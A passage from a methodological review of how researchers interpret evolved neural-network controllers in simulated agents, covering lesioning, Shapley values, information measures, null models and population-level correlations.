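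When connections were lesioned one at a time, removing neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including this one, did almost no harm. Lesioning several connections at once helped to explain why. This analysis gave the self-connection a high positive value and gave a negative value to an input that excites neuron 0. Single lesions had ranked that input as unimportant.

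Neuron 0 stands for the choice to do nothing. The input pushes the agent towards that choice, and the neuron's inhibitory self-connection counteracts the input. Cutting the self-connection lets neuron 0 win too often, and the agent freezes. Cutting the input as well restores normal play, so evolution could simply have removed the input instead of adding a connection to cancel it. The recovery resembles the Sprague effect in animals and people, in which a second injury partly reverses the harm done by the first.

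The explanation fits the two connections well but the neuron as a whole less well. In the analysis of whole neurons, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to its self-connection. But lesioning the whole neuron also removes the harmful input, so cancelling that input cannot be why the neuron as a whole is valuable.

### Damage outside the normal range

A damaged network may work in a way the intact one never does. Many interneurons in the foraging agents provide fairly steady background input to other neurons. Silencing such an interneuron removes this input along with any information the neuron carries, and the other neurons may then fail for lack of input. An interneuron's measured contribution therefore depends on the lesioning method.

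Saggie-Wexler and colleagues reduced this problem by making a lesioned neuron fire at random but at its normal average rate. Informational lesioning goes further by treating the lesioned neuron as a noisy channel, and the experimenter can turn the noise down until the neuron behaves almost normally. When functional contribution analysis was tested on evolved agents, lighter lesions gave more accurate predictions and brought the contributions closer to fixed values. These values are supposed to reflect each neuron's importance in the intact controller.

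Very light lesions, however, can hide redundancy. Suppose each neuron in the three-neuron agent independently fails 1% of the time. A and B then fail together only 0.01% of the time, so nearly all the lost points are due to C. The result is close to that of single lesions, which also miss the redundancy between A and B. Heavy lesions are better for finding which neurons could take over from others, while light lesions are better for finding which neurons the undamaged agent depends on from moment to moment.

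### Contributions to what?

A neuron's contribution can only be defined relative to some measure of performance. In the agent that counts to seven, Saggie-Wexler and colleagues lesioned only the neurons' ability to carry voltage over from step to step. In neuron 1, this ability mattered to the agent's overall fitness but contributed nothing to its counting. In neuron 7, it mattered to both, although it changed the neuron's firing in only about 3% of the agent's steps. In two other neurons, it changed firing much more often but contributed little.

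A neuron's estimated contribution depends on how performance is measured, so it is useful to have several measures. Ruppin describes a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each task, which shows how specialised each neuron is and how widely each task is spread across the network. For a foraging agent, the columns might be finding the food zone, staying in it and avoiding poison. The experimenter still has to choose the tasks, and lesions cannot link a neuron to a behaviour that is not measured.

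Jonas and Kording showed in 2017 how badly that choice can mislead. As Fakhar and Hilgetag recount, they simulated a microprocessor, disabled each transistor in turn and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for particular games. Engineers know that a transistor carries out a simple function that is not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to infer that these transistors are specialised for those games. Jonas and Kording called the lesion results "grossly misleading".

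Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the microprocessor study as a reason to lesion several elements at once. This would correct for redundancy among the transistors, but it would still assign each transistor a share in starting a game, which misdescribes its job. They acknowledge that a Shapley value does not show what an element computes, and they recommend using it to decide where to look. The study of counting agents is a good example, because it tested one narrow ability and then traced the activity step by step.

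### The cost for larger networks

The number of tests grows quickly even for small controllers. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, about 70,000 lesion sets in total. At 16 games per set, a network of 19 neurons required more than a million games. For interactions between pairs of connections, they cut the sample to 100 orders and accepted less certain results. Agents in random worlds also need many repetitions. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues averaged each fitness measurement over 5,000 lives. At that rate, testing every lesion set of a ten-neuron agent would take 5.1 million lives.

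Researchers have nevertheless applied Shapley values to much bigger networks outside agent simulations, often by treating a group of neurons as one unit. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values destroyed the classifier's accuracy.

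Dixit and colleagues analysed the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which has billions of weights, by lesioning its 256 "experts", subnetworks that each process only some of the text. This took just under nine days on one graphics processor. They also extended the method to outputs with many parts, such as images, so each unit has a map of contributions instead of a single score. As in networks with duplicate neurons, large weights did not necessarily indicate important units.

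## Finding what neurons encode by recording their activity

Lesions can show that an agent needs a neuron, but not what the neuron responds to. To find that out, researchers record its activity while the agent behaves and compare the recording with events in the world. They can use information theory to express the result in bits.

### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain someone is about it before looking. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

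H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

An event that is as likely to happen as not has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Suppose food lies in front of an agent half the time, and one of its neurons is on in 90% of the moments with food and 10% of the moments without. The uncertainty about food is 1 bit. The chance of food is 90% when the neuron is on and 10% when it is off, so either way the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The neuron therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about food.

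This number depends on the agent's environment as well as on the neuron. If food is present only 10% of the time and the neuron responds exactly as before, the number falls to about 0.21 bits, although no weight has changed. It falls because there is less uncertainty about food to remove, and because food is absent half the time the neuron is on.

### Correlated, informative or used

Someone who says that a neuron "encodes" food may mean that its activity correlates with food, that it carries information about food, or that the agent uses it to act on food. The usual correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relations. For example, a neuron might be on when food is at a middle distance and off when food is near or far. If the three distances are equally common, the neuron's activity has zero correlation with distance but carries 0.92 bits of information about it.

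Mutual information detects any kind of dependence between a neuron's activity and a variable, but it does not show whether the agent uses that information. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can carry 0.53 bits of information about food, yet the agent would behave identically without it.

Recording neurons one at a time can also miss information. Suppose two neurons are each on half the time, whether or not food is present, but their states always match when there is food and always differ when there is none. An observer could tell whether food is present by comparing the two neurons, but not by recording either one alone. Ruling out such cases would require checking every group of neurons, and the number of groups grows as fast as the number of lesion sets.

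### Information beyond the sensors

A neuron that merely copies a food sensor carries as much information about food as the sensor does. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, wanted a measure that leaves such copies out. They compare a copying network to a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene but contains nothing beyond what came through the lens. A representation, in their sense, stands in for something that the senses do not currently show. They measure it as

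R = H(E:M|S) = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S)

where E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the controller's hidden and output neurons, S is the state of the sensors, and I(E:M:S) is the information that all three share. R is thus what the neurons add for someone who already knows the sensor readings. If an agent glimpses whether food lies behind a wall, and a step later its sensors read the same either way, a neuron that has stored the glimpse gives an R of up to 1 bit. A neuron that copies the current sensor reading gives zero.

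Marstaller and colleagues tested R on a harder version of Beer's catching task. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally left or right through a world 20 units high and 20 wide. The agent has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Its four sensors point straight up and have a gap in the middle, so only three of the eight possible readings identify the block's size. The agent therefore has to compare readings from different moments, which requires memory.

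The team evolved neural networks with ten hidden neurons and evolvable wiring, and "Markov brains", in which logic gates connect nodes that are either on or off. Each kind of controller had 200 runs of 10,000 generations. R rose on average in both kinds, but more in the Markov brains. Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 runs, while the best neural network made the right choice in 77 of 80 trials. At the end of evolution, R correlated with fitness at 0.55 among the Markov brains and at −0.10 among the neural networks, where the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

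R is a poor guide to success among controllers with connection weights. In an earlier experiment by Marstaller and colleagues, neural networks with fixed wiring became fitter while their R stayed about the same. The team suspects that neural networks have more trouble storing information about the world because their neurons can compute fewer kinds of function than logic gates can. The result may also be partly due to how the team calculated R, which involved reducing each hidden neuron's graded output to on or off. They argue that this does not bias R, but their argument applies to fine divisions of a neuron's range, and dividing the range in two can only discard information.

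Researchers can also calculate R for a single node and a single feature of the world. In a Markov brain with a perfect score, some nodes held information mainly about one feature, such as the block's size or direction, and others about several. In both kinds of controller, the internal states carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present. Marstaller and colleagues point out that an agent needs at least two steps to detect which way a block is moving. They chose the features themselves and acknowledge that this introduces a bias, since R measures information only about the features they included.

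For the same Markov brain, a logic program produced eight exact rules, one for each working node. Marstaller and colleagues still call such designs "epistemically opaque", meaning that people do not understand them at a fundamental level even when they have the complete rules. R at least shows which nodes to examine for a given feature.

### Memory in neurons and in position

Beer and Paul Williams used both information theory and dynamical systems theory to analyse an agent. Two objects fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. It therefore has to retain the first object's size until the second arrives.

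The information analysis compares a neuron's state at the same moment across many trials. The neuron carries information about the first object's size if its state varies with that size. Repeating the comparison for every moment shows which neurons still carry this information after the first object has gone, and when information about the relative size of the two objects appears.

The dynamical analysis tracks the network's state through each trial. Early in the second object's fall, the state moves toward the same attractor in every trial. A bifurcation then leaves two attractors, one for trials that end in a catch and one for those that end in avoidance.

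These accounts agree on when the agent makes its choice. One neuron carries the most information about relative size while the paths for catching and avoiding are farthest apart. This is expected, because a neuron's state can carry information about relative size only if it differs between the two kinds of trial. The information analysis shows where the network stores the remembered size, and the dynamical analysis explains how the network's state leads to one movement or the other. Beer therefore treats the two theories as different ways of describing the same agent, and sees little point in asking which is right.

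Some agents evolved to do this task almost entirely with their neurons, while others relied heavily on their bodies. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool* (2021) describes agents of the second kind, which Williams and colleagues had reported in 2008. These agents moved away from the falling object until their position carried nearly perfect information about its size. Other agents were about as accurate without this strategy. Anyone who recorded only the neurons of such a position-reliant agent could miss its memory of the object's size. R could also leave this memory out, because it counts only internal states. In a simulation, researchers can easily avoid this problem by recording the body's position and calculating its information in the same way.

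Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, studied how movement affects what an agent can remember. The agents' controllers are tables with a few memory states, not neural networks. Each agent starts in a grid cell chosen at random, independently of everything else, and its only sensor indicates which neighbouring cell is nearest to a signal source. Any information about the starting cell in the agent's memory must therefore have flowed there during the run, whereas in an ordinary recording a third factor might have influenced both the memory and the variable it is compared with. An agent's fitness was the amount of information about the starting cell that its memory held at the end of the run.

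Agents that could move freely stored clearly more about their starting cell than agents that had to go where the sensor pointed. One evolved controller with eight memory states recorded features such as whether the starting cell was in the north or south half. It also recorded whether the cell was odd or even, like the alternating squares of a chessboard, a feature few researchers would think to test a neuron for.

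Langer and Ay (2024), in *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity*, measured the information flows among the controller, body and environment of simple simulated agents. Earlier work had found that a suitable body can greatly reduce the complexity the controller needs, but Langer and Ay found that the controller first has to capture the relevant dynamics of the environment. Likewise, an agent that uses its position to store a size still needs a controller that moves it to the right place.

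### Scanning a fighter's brain

In *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen developed a rougher method for controllers with hundreds of neurons. They modelled it on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which neuroscientists use to see which parts of a brain respond to a stimulus. Their creatures, discs with horns and jointed arms, can see colours, hear sounds and feel contact, and they fight one against one or two against two. Bodies and networks evolved together for 2,000 generations, and the team examined the 192 champions.

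To scan a creature, the researchers pin it in the middle of an empty arena and swing its heading from side to side. They apply a stimulus for 100 time steps, remove it for another 100, and do this three times. This gives 300 readings of each neuron with the stimulus and 300 without. They then use a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, to determine whether the neuron's activity differs between the two conditions. If it does, they label the neuron with that stimulus. The stimuli include a sudden injury, a touch, the sight of an ally or an opponent, and the sounds each makes.

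Neurons with the same combination of labels form a module. One module might contain all the neurons that respond to touch and injury but not to pain signals, and neurons without any label form a neutral module. This grouping reduces a complex network of connections to a diagram with a few nodes. Membership means only that the neurons respond to the same test stimuli, so they may lie far apart and have different functions.

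Depending on the type of contest, between 44% and 63% of the champions had at least one module for touch, injury or pain. For sight the range was 56% to 60%, and for sound 35% to 52%. These figures may be too high, because a neuron's state at one time step tends to resemble its state at the next, so 300 readings provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones would. The researchers made the test stricter to allow for the number of neurons, but this does not correct for the similarity between successive readings.

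The modules were most useful when the researchers watched them during fights. One creature charged its opponent, and activity in its module for touch and injury dipped several times during the fight. After the third large dip, the signals to its left motor and elbow changed, and the creature turned and fled.

In another creature, the modules for allies and opponents became much more active when an opponent's green forearm covered three cells of the creature's retina. Godin-Dubois and colleagues interpret this as range-finding, since a limb covers more of the retina when it is closer. The labels "ally" and "opponent" would have been misleading without the recordings from the fight, because both modules seem to track how much of the view the limb fills.

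### One number for a whole controller

Integrated information, written Φ, describes a network as a whole. It measures how much information the network carries from one time step to the next beyond what its parts carry separately. Suppose two nodes, each on or off at random, swap their states at every step. Neither node's present state reveals anything about its own previous state, but the pair preserves both bits, so Φ is 2. If each node keeps its own state instead, the pair still preserves both bits, but Φ is zero because the nodes do this separately. The formula is

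Φ = Σₖ H(Pₖ|Pₖ′) − H(X|X′)

where X is the state of the whole network, Pₖ is the state of part k, and a prime marks the state one step later. The parts are those into which the network divides most easily, after a correction for their size. Finding them means comparing all possible divisions, of which there are 115,975 for ten nodes and more than 10 billion for 16.

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, measured Φ in agents that travel through a long series of walls, each with one doorway. While an agent stands in a doorway, a sensor indicates whether the next doorway is to the right. The signal disappears when the agent steps out, so the agent must store it to use it. The team evolved the controllers, which were Markov brains with 12 nodes and probabilistic gates, in 64 runs of 50,000 generations each.

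At the end, fitness across the 64 runs had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Φ of each network's most integrated group of nodes, 0.63 with the information that sensor readings carry about the next action, and 0.34 with the total information that the network carries from step to step. Edlund and colleagues suggest that Φ correlates most strongly with fitness because the task requires agents to combine memory with current sensor readings.

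A high Φ does not show how an agent finds the doorways, so the team had to work out two agents' methods from their wiring and from tests on individual nodes. The best agent reached 88% of the maximum fitness, close to the 93% of a hand-written controller. One of its nodes stores the doorway signal until the agent reaches the next wall, and the agent then turns left or right accordingly. An agent from another run reached 74% with a different method. By default, its corresponding node is set for a doorway that is not to the right. A signal for "right" changes the setting until the agent has started moving that way, and feedback from the motor nodes keeps track of the movement.

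Φ is defined without reference to doorways, walls or turns, so it could not have supplied these explanations. Edlund and colleagues note that even a brain that dreams without acting could have a high Φ.

### Testing whether the agent uses the information

A network may carry information that has no effect on what the agent does. In Klyubin and colleagues' experiment, the fitness score rewarded the information itself, so the agents did not need to act on what their memory held at the end. One of the fighting creatures had neurons that responded to touch and injury while it was pinned, but nothing hit its main body in its latest fights, so those neurons could not have helped it respond to such blows. They may have helped its ancestors.

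Recordings alone can rule out that an agent is using a piece of information, but they cannot confirm that it is. If the agent's sensors and internal states together carry no information about food at some moment, its next action cannot depend on the food. If they do carry some, a researcher has to interfere with the network to find out whether the agent uses it.

Lesioning a neuron to test whether it carries information also removes its background input to other neurons. Edlund and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of information by clamping a node's output, first at 0 and then at 1. If both changes lower the agent's fitness, the node stores or processes information. If only one does, the agent performs just as well with the node fixed at the other value, so the node's variation doesn't matter. In the best maze agent, only the node that stores the doorway signal affected fitness,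 although the other three internal nodes were also connected to the network.

Researchers can also interfere with a signal outside the network. Godin-Dubois and colleagues studied two identical fighters that exchanged short calls, muting one at a time. When they muted the first, its partner's calls changed, and the muted fighter lost its target and drifted away. When they muted the second, its partner called repeatedly on a different channel, but both still attacked the same opponent. The calls therefore affect the behaviour of at least one fighter. The experiment does not show that the modules labelled for sound are responsible, because the researchers silenced the calls and left the modules intact. To test the modules, they would have to disturb those neurons while the fighters could still hear each other.

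## Relating networks to behaviour across a whole population

Godin-Dubois and colleagues could mute two fighters in turn and watch what happened. Nobody can do this for every agent in an evolving population, which may hold hundreds of agents at once and tens of thousands over a run. Researchers who study whole populations therefore look for network properties that go with particular behaviours, rather than working out how one agent's network produces its behaviour. They calculate a number for each network, such as the density of its connections, and follow it as the population evolves or compare it between populations that behave differently. The result is a correlation, and the main difficulty is finding out what explains it.

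### PolyWorld and its null model

Larry Yaeger introduced PolyWorld in 1994. Its agents live on a flat plain with patches of food. At every step, the program draws the scene from each agent's viewpoint and feeds a strip of the image to neurons for red, green and blue. Two more inputs carry the agent's energy level and random noise. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the brightness of the agent's front and the width of its view. Every action uses energy. If two agents touch while both are trying to mate, they produce a child whose genome combines theirs, with some mutations. PolyWorld has no fitness function, so genes spread only if the agents that carry them survive and reproduce.

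Agents evolved different ways of life in different versions of this world. Where food was plentiful and the world had no edges, they ran straight ahead, eating and mating all the time. Where falling off the edge was fatal, they spun in tight circles. Where parents did not have to give energy to their young, agents stayed almost still and ate each other.

A PolyWorld child inherits a genome that sets the number of neurons in each group, the density of connections between groups and the rate at which those connections learn, but it does not inherit its parents' weights. Its weights start at random values, and a learning rule changes them before birth and throughout life. A weight increases when the two neurons it connects are both more than half active or both less than half active, and decreases when one is above half and the other below. Two agents with the same genome can therefore have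 different weights, which is one reason to compare whole-network properties rather than individual connections.

Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, ran and analysed ten PolyWorld populations for 15,000 steps, with 137,740 agents in all. Each population started as 180 agents with identical, very simple genomes. If a property increases from such a start, it has not necessarily helped the agents, because networks that can hardly get simpler tend to become more complex through mutation alone.

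To allow for this, Yaeger and his colleagues had developed a null model, a comparison case that lacks the factor under study. The program records the time of every birth and death in a normal run, then runs a second population on the same schedule. For each recorded birth it mates two agents chosen at random, and for each recorded death it removes one at random. The second population has the same size and the same mutations per birth, but good foragers have no more children than bad ones. In Williams's normal runs, the agents ate and mated more over time, while both rates stayed roughly flat in the replayed runs.

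### What changed in the networks

Williams calculated several measures of each network from the agent's weights at death, and tested whether these measures rose faster in the ten normal runs than in their ten replays.

The first measure, complexity, is the part of a network's entropy that comes from interactions between its neurons, divided by the number of neurons n:

C = (1/n) [H(X) − Σᵢ H(xᵢ | all the other neurons)]

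Ten on-off neurons that switch independently have a complexity, C, of zero. If all ten copy the same random signal, C is 0.1 bits. If they switch at random except that an even number of them is always on, C is 0.9 bits, because the states of any nine determine the state of the tenth. A high C requires neurons that vary a lot and still depend on one another.

Small-worldness describes the wiring. A small-world network has tight local clusters and also short routes between distant neurons. Williams treated a connection of weight w as a road of length 1/|w| and calculated the network's efficiency:

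E = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ 1/dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest route from neuron i to neuron j, and the sum is over all pairs. Global efficiency is E for the whole network. Local efficiency is E among the neurons connected to a given neuron, averaged over all neurons. Small-worldness is the product of the two.

State space expansion is closely related to the Lyapunov exponent. Williams copied a network, shifted the copy's state by a millionth, and measured the factor by which the distance between the two states changed at each step. The average factor is below 1 in ordered networks and above 1 in chaotic ones. Networks with a factor near 1 are called "critical", and many researchers suspect they are best at storing and passing on information.

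The remaining measures come from information theory. Active information storage is the mutual information between a neuron's last ten states and its next one. Collective transfer entropy is the information that the latest states of all its input neurons add about its next state, beyond what those ten states provide. Separable information is the sum of the information each source provides on its own. It becomes negative at moments when the sources are misleading if taken separately, which is a sign that the neuron is combining its inputs in a less obvious way.

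During the first few thousand steps, as the agents adapted to their world over the generations, nearly all of these measures rose significantly faster with selection than without. Storage stayed very small, so the agents needed little memory. State space expansion levelled off well below 1. Williams concludes that evolution selects for critical dynamics, but the results show only a move towards criticality from very rigid beginnings.

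Transfer entropy rose for about a thousand steps and then, contrary to expectation, fell. The fall was significant against the null model. Williams attributes it to individual neurons varying less and so having less information to pass on, though it is unclear why information storage did not fall for the same reason.

Williams also measured the networks outside their closed loop with the environment, feeding them random noise for complexity and the information measures, and no input at all for state space expansion. This makes networks comparable, since an agent in an empty corner of the world would otherwise look simpler than it is. Complexity measured with noise correlated at 0.85 with complexity measured from activity recorded during life. But noise is nothing like what a foraging agent sees, so the measures describe a network's capabilities more than its activity during the agent's life.

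### Harder worlds

If these properties help agents survive, they should be more pronounced where survival is harder. Williams built three worlds with the same supply of energy. In the first, small food items are spread evenly, and agents do well enough by turning in circles. In the second, items are ten times as large and appear a tenth as often, so agents have to see food and go to it. The third adds red poison, which can kill a healthy agent in one meal. Agents there evolved to stay in tight flocks and hardly move until food appeared with a clear path to it.

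Williams also fixed the genes for the body. In the earlier runs, selection had stabilised the gene for physical strength more strongly than any other, and its values had settled low because weak agents use less energy. Some of those agents' success was therefore due to their bodies. With the bodies fixed, evolution could act only on the networks.

Ten populations evolved in each world. Complexity, small-worldness, state space expansion, storage, and the positive and negative parts of separable information all increased from the first world to the second and from the second to the third. Williams left out transfer entropy because its earlier trend was hard to interpret. The omission is understandable, but it means the one measure that had contradicted the hypothesis was not tested again.

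### What the null model holds fixed

A null model can remove more than its users intend. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, describes a case in which this changed the conclusion. Park tested whether an adult fruit fly's connectome, the map of connections in its nervous system, gave evolution a better start than random wiring. Park compressed the connectome into a controller with 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 cells from the fly's learning centre, and put it into simulated agents that forage by smell, sight and taste.

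For the comparison, Park randomised the connectome in two standard ways. One moves each neuron's outgoing connections to random targets, and the other swaps the targets of pairs of connections so that every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. Populations of 512 agents then evolved from each kind of wiring for 600 generations, in four worlds and with ten random seeds. Average fitness over the whole run, which Park had registered in advance as the main outcome, did not differ detectably. But by the last test, agents with the fly's wiring scored lower than those with either random version, by 0.22 and 0.20 points. For scale, agents with the fly's wiring scored about 2.4 in two of the worlds in a later experiment.

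Randomising the wiring gave the controllers a reflex from smell to movement, which is very useful to an agent that lives by finding smelly food. In the connectome, a smell signal typically passes through several neurons before it reaches the ones that command movement, and only 0.012% of the smell receptors' output goes directly to these movement neurons. Randomising raised this share to more than 10%. The random controllers' better results are therefore not good evidence that real wiring is worse than random wiring.

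Park then made random versions that kept every connection leaving a sensory neuron or entering a movement neuron, and shuffled only the other connections. The connectome differed from these by an average of +0.002 and −0.074, both within the 0.10 margin Park had set for calling two conditions equivalent. The second result is borderline, since it would fail with a margin of 0.075.

Park also tested the reflex by adding it to the connectome. The program takes a connection from a smell receptor to some neuron X and another from a neuron Y to a movement neuron, then swaps their targets so that the receptor drives movement directly and Y drives X. A sham version breaks the same two connections plus a third, from Z to W, and rotates the targets so that the receptor drives W and Z drives movement. Both versions disturb the edge of the network equally often, but only the first creates shortcuts.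 The connectome with shortcuts scored 0.60 points higher than the sham, which scored almost the same as the untouched connectome. Blocking smell lowered the scores of the agents with shortcuts by 1.18 points and those of the sham agents by 0.35.

PolyWorld's null model raises a similar question because it removes selection from everything at once, including the genes for connection density and learning rate. Williams found that connections became denser and stronger under selection, and that small-worldness rose roughly in line with a network's average connection strength. If every weight doubles, the length of every connection in the efficiency formula halves, so both efficiencies double and small-worldness quadruples, even though the network's arrangement is unchanged. Stronger connections can also increase state space expansion. The trends may therefore largely reflect selection for strong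 connections. One could check this by shuffling each evolved network's connections while keeping their number and weights. If the shuffled networks were just as small-world, selection for a small-world arrangement would not be needed to explain the trend.

In Park's experiments, setting the interior weights of evolved agents to zero reduced their fitness by 18% to 23%, and shuffling those weights reduced it by 46% to 55%, regardless of the wiring the agents had started from. Incorrect signals from the interior were evidently more harmful than no signals. These results show that the agents relied on their interior wiring, but not that the task requires it.

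Evolution may have barely changed the weights. In an earlier version of the model, they moved by only 0.5% to 3% of their initial spread over 250 generations, so comparing the interior weights of an early agent and a late one would have shown almost no difference. Meanwhile, the gains (which scale signals), the leaks (which set how fast activity fades) and the readouts from movement neurons to actions moved by about 6 to 11 times their initial standard deviations. Park does not attribute the improvement to these parameters, because showing this would require freezing them and evolving the agents again.

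### Linear controllers and flock patterns

PolyWorld's measures provide little information about particular behaviours. In *Evolving Neural Networks Reveal Emergent Collective Behavior from Minimal Agent Interactions*, Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha (2024) tried to relate a property of the controllers to the shape of the swarm. They used the same eight-neuron controller as the 2026 swarm and a similar fitness score, with each agent attending to six neighbours. They varied the noise, field of view and maximum turning speed over at least 336 simulations and found twelve patterns, from disordered motion to lanes, bands, flocks and swarms.

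For each pattern, they fitted a straight-line model to the controllers:

turn ≈ β₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β₁₂v₁₂

The inputs v are the neighbours' relative positions. R² is the share of the variation in the turns that the model reproduces. If R² is close to 1, the controller in effect adds up its neighbours' positions with fixed weights, and twelve numbers and a constant describe it well. If R² is low, the effect of one neighbour depends on where the others are, or on how far away that neighbour is.

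Giardini and colleagues found the more linear controllers mainly in disordered groups and lanes, and the less linear ones in swarms and flocks. They also drew the network of the fittest agent for each pattern. In lanes, the nearest neighbours had large weights, and the agent roughly averaged the rest. In bands, the nearest neighbours had similar weights. In sparse flocks and swarms, more distant neighbours had larger weights.

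Giardini and colleagues' general claim that complex patterns go with non-linear networks does not hold up well. To measure complexity, they linked all agents within 2.5 units of each other and calculated the spectral gap of the resulting graph, which is small when the group is poorly connected and could easily split. They count patterns with a small gap as complex. They acknowledge that sparse flocks and swarms broke the rule, since these had fairly large gaps, which makes them simple, but highly non-linear controllers. Lanes are an even clearer exception. They had the three smallest gaps of all twelve patterns, between 0.18 and 0.24, and so should count as the most complex, yet the paper treats them as simple. It also describes laminar flow (in which the whole group moves smoothly together), sparse flocks and stationary swarms as linear in one place and highly non-linear in another.

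R² also depends on the range of the inputs, not just on the weights. For a single neuron that computes tanh(v), a straight line fits the output almost perfectly when v ranges evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, with an R² above 0.99. If v ranges evenly from −5 to 5, the R² is about 0.88. Readings from a tight group may therefore give a more linear fit than readings from a loose one, even if the controllers are identical.

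The patterns also varied with noise: lanes and laminar flow dominated at low levels, flocks at intermediate levels and swarms at high levels. The noise level could shape both the pattern and the controllers that evolve in it, so the two could be correlated even if neither caused the other. Moving controllers from a lane into the conditions that produce flocks would help to separate the effect of noise from a direct link between controller and pattern. The drawings are even weaker evidence because they show only one agent per pattern, and other agents may work differently, since different networks can produce the same behaviour (degeneracy).

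### Naming behaviour among thousands of agents

Giardini and colleagues could classify a swarm as a lane by looking at it, but in larger ecologies researchers have to define a behaviour before they can count it.

JaxLife is a simulation in which agents with memory evolve alongside robots that they can reprogram by sending messages. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report simple forms of farming, tool use and communication in it, each based on a different kind of evidence. The evidence for farming is a series of snapshots in which agents build diagonal strips of fertile land and travel along them. The evidence for tool use is the high average strength of the robots' soil-improving action during the same period. This shows that the robots contributed, but it is weak evidence that the agents were using them as tools, because any message from an agent can change a robot's program.

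To study communication, Lu and colleagues calculated how much a slight change in the messages an agent received would change its actions. This measure, called saliency, depends directly on the weights. It generally rose over time, but stayed near zero with 256 agents. Saliency reduces a whole network to one number, and it does not show which connections respond to messages or what the messages do for the agents. Lu and colleagues add that results can vary greatly with the starting conditions.

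Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, scaled their simulations to more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million cells. Each agent has its own network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, so a population of that size has around a billion parameters in total. A child inherits its single parent's weights with a little random noise added.

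In one of Bejjani and colleagues' worlds, a beach, agents need water from the sea. Those that wander inland die there and leave their biomass, the material agents need to reproduce, on dry land. Some populations evolve agents that walk inland, collect this biomass and return. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and say it has occurred when the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. This definition is objective and easy to compute, but it only shows that mining occurs in a population, not which agents do it.

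Some studies of whole populations explain behaviour by the agents' sensors and the size of their world. Populations with a compass evolved mining in every run on grids of 256 by 256 cells or larger, whereas those without one usually failed to develop it and often died out. In an ocean world, agents that could see moved less, ate more and killed in about 75% of their attacks. Some blind populations also had high kill rates, perhaps because the agents were packed so tightly that attacks rarely missed. A high kill rate may therefore come from either aiming or crowding.

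Removing a sensor before evolution starts differs from lesioning an evolved agent. It shows that populations need directional information to evolve mining reliably, but not how the compass signal passes through a miner's weights to its movements. Neither Bejjani and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues trace a behaviour that far.

### Relatives are not independent cases

Members of a large population are related, so a correlation across them can be weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose one early agent happens to have both a dense network and a habit of turning left, and half the population descends from it. Density and left turns will then be correlated across hundreds of agents, although the two traits came together only once and by accident.

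A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n agents from one run resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about ten.

The safest remedy is to treat a whole run as one case, as Williams did in comparing ten normal runs with ten replays. However, the tests comparing harder and easier worlds appear to count each agent as a separate case. If so, their very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The direction of the differences may well be right, since each world had ten runs.

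Park also used whole runs, and found that ten can be too few. In the world with safe food and a harmless predator, one of the random versions with a shuffled interior beat the connectome by 0.26 points, a statistically significant result based on about three million simulated lives. In ten more runs, the connectome was slightly ahead.

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species, and they correct for it with family trees. A simulation can record the tree exactly, so a researcher can compare each child with its parents to see whether changes in the network tend to come with changes in behaviour. In the example, the descendants' network density and left turns would count as evidence only if they kept changing together.

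### A trend is not a mechanism

Even a trend that survives these checks may not explain what any agent does. In longer PolyWorld runs that Yaeger and his colleagues reported in 2008, network complexity at first rose faster with selection. By about step 7,000, the replayed populations, which evolved without selection, had become more complex than the normal ones. They remained so until the end, although their agents never learned to forage. Selection apparently preserved networks once they were good enough, while the unselected networks continued to drift towards the complexity of random genomes.

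The same group also bred agents for complexity. These agents became far more complex than any natural population, but they mostly turned in tight circles and ignored food and mates. Complexity may help an agent up to a point, but it does not produce foraging.

Williams also looked among individual agents for a link between their networks and plausible signs of success, such as lifespan, food eaten and number of children. The relations were complicated and hard to interpret, so the later experiments varied the world instead. A relation between averages can exist without a matching one among individuals, just as an average controller may not match any working agent.

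In a single late PolyWorld agent, separable information tended to become negative when the agent was interacting with others, which hints at a closer link between this measure and behaviour. Recordings from more agents could show whether the pattern is general. Testing whether the measured property causes the behaviour would take an intervention like Park's shortcuts.

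## Circuits in controllers trained by reinforcement learning

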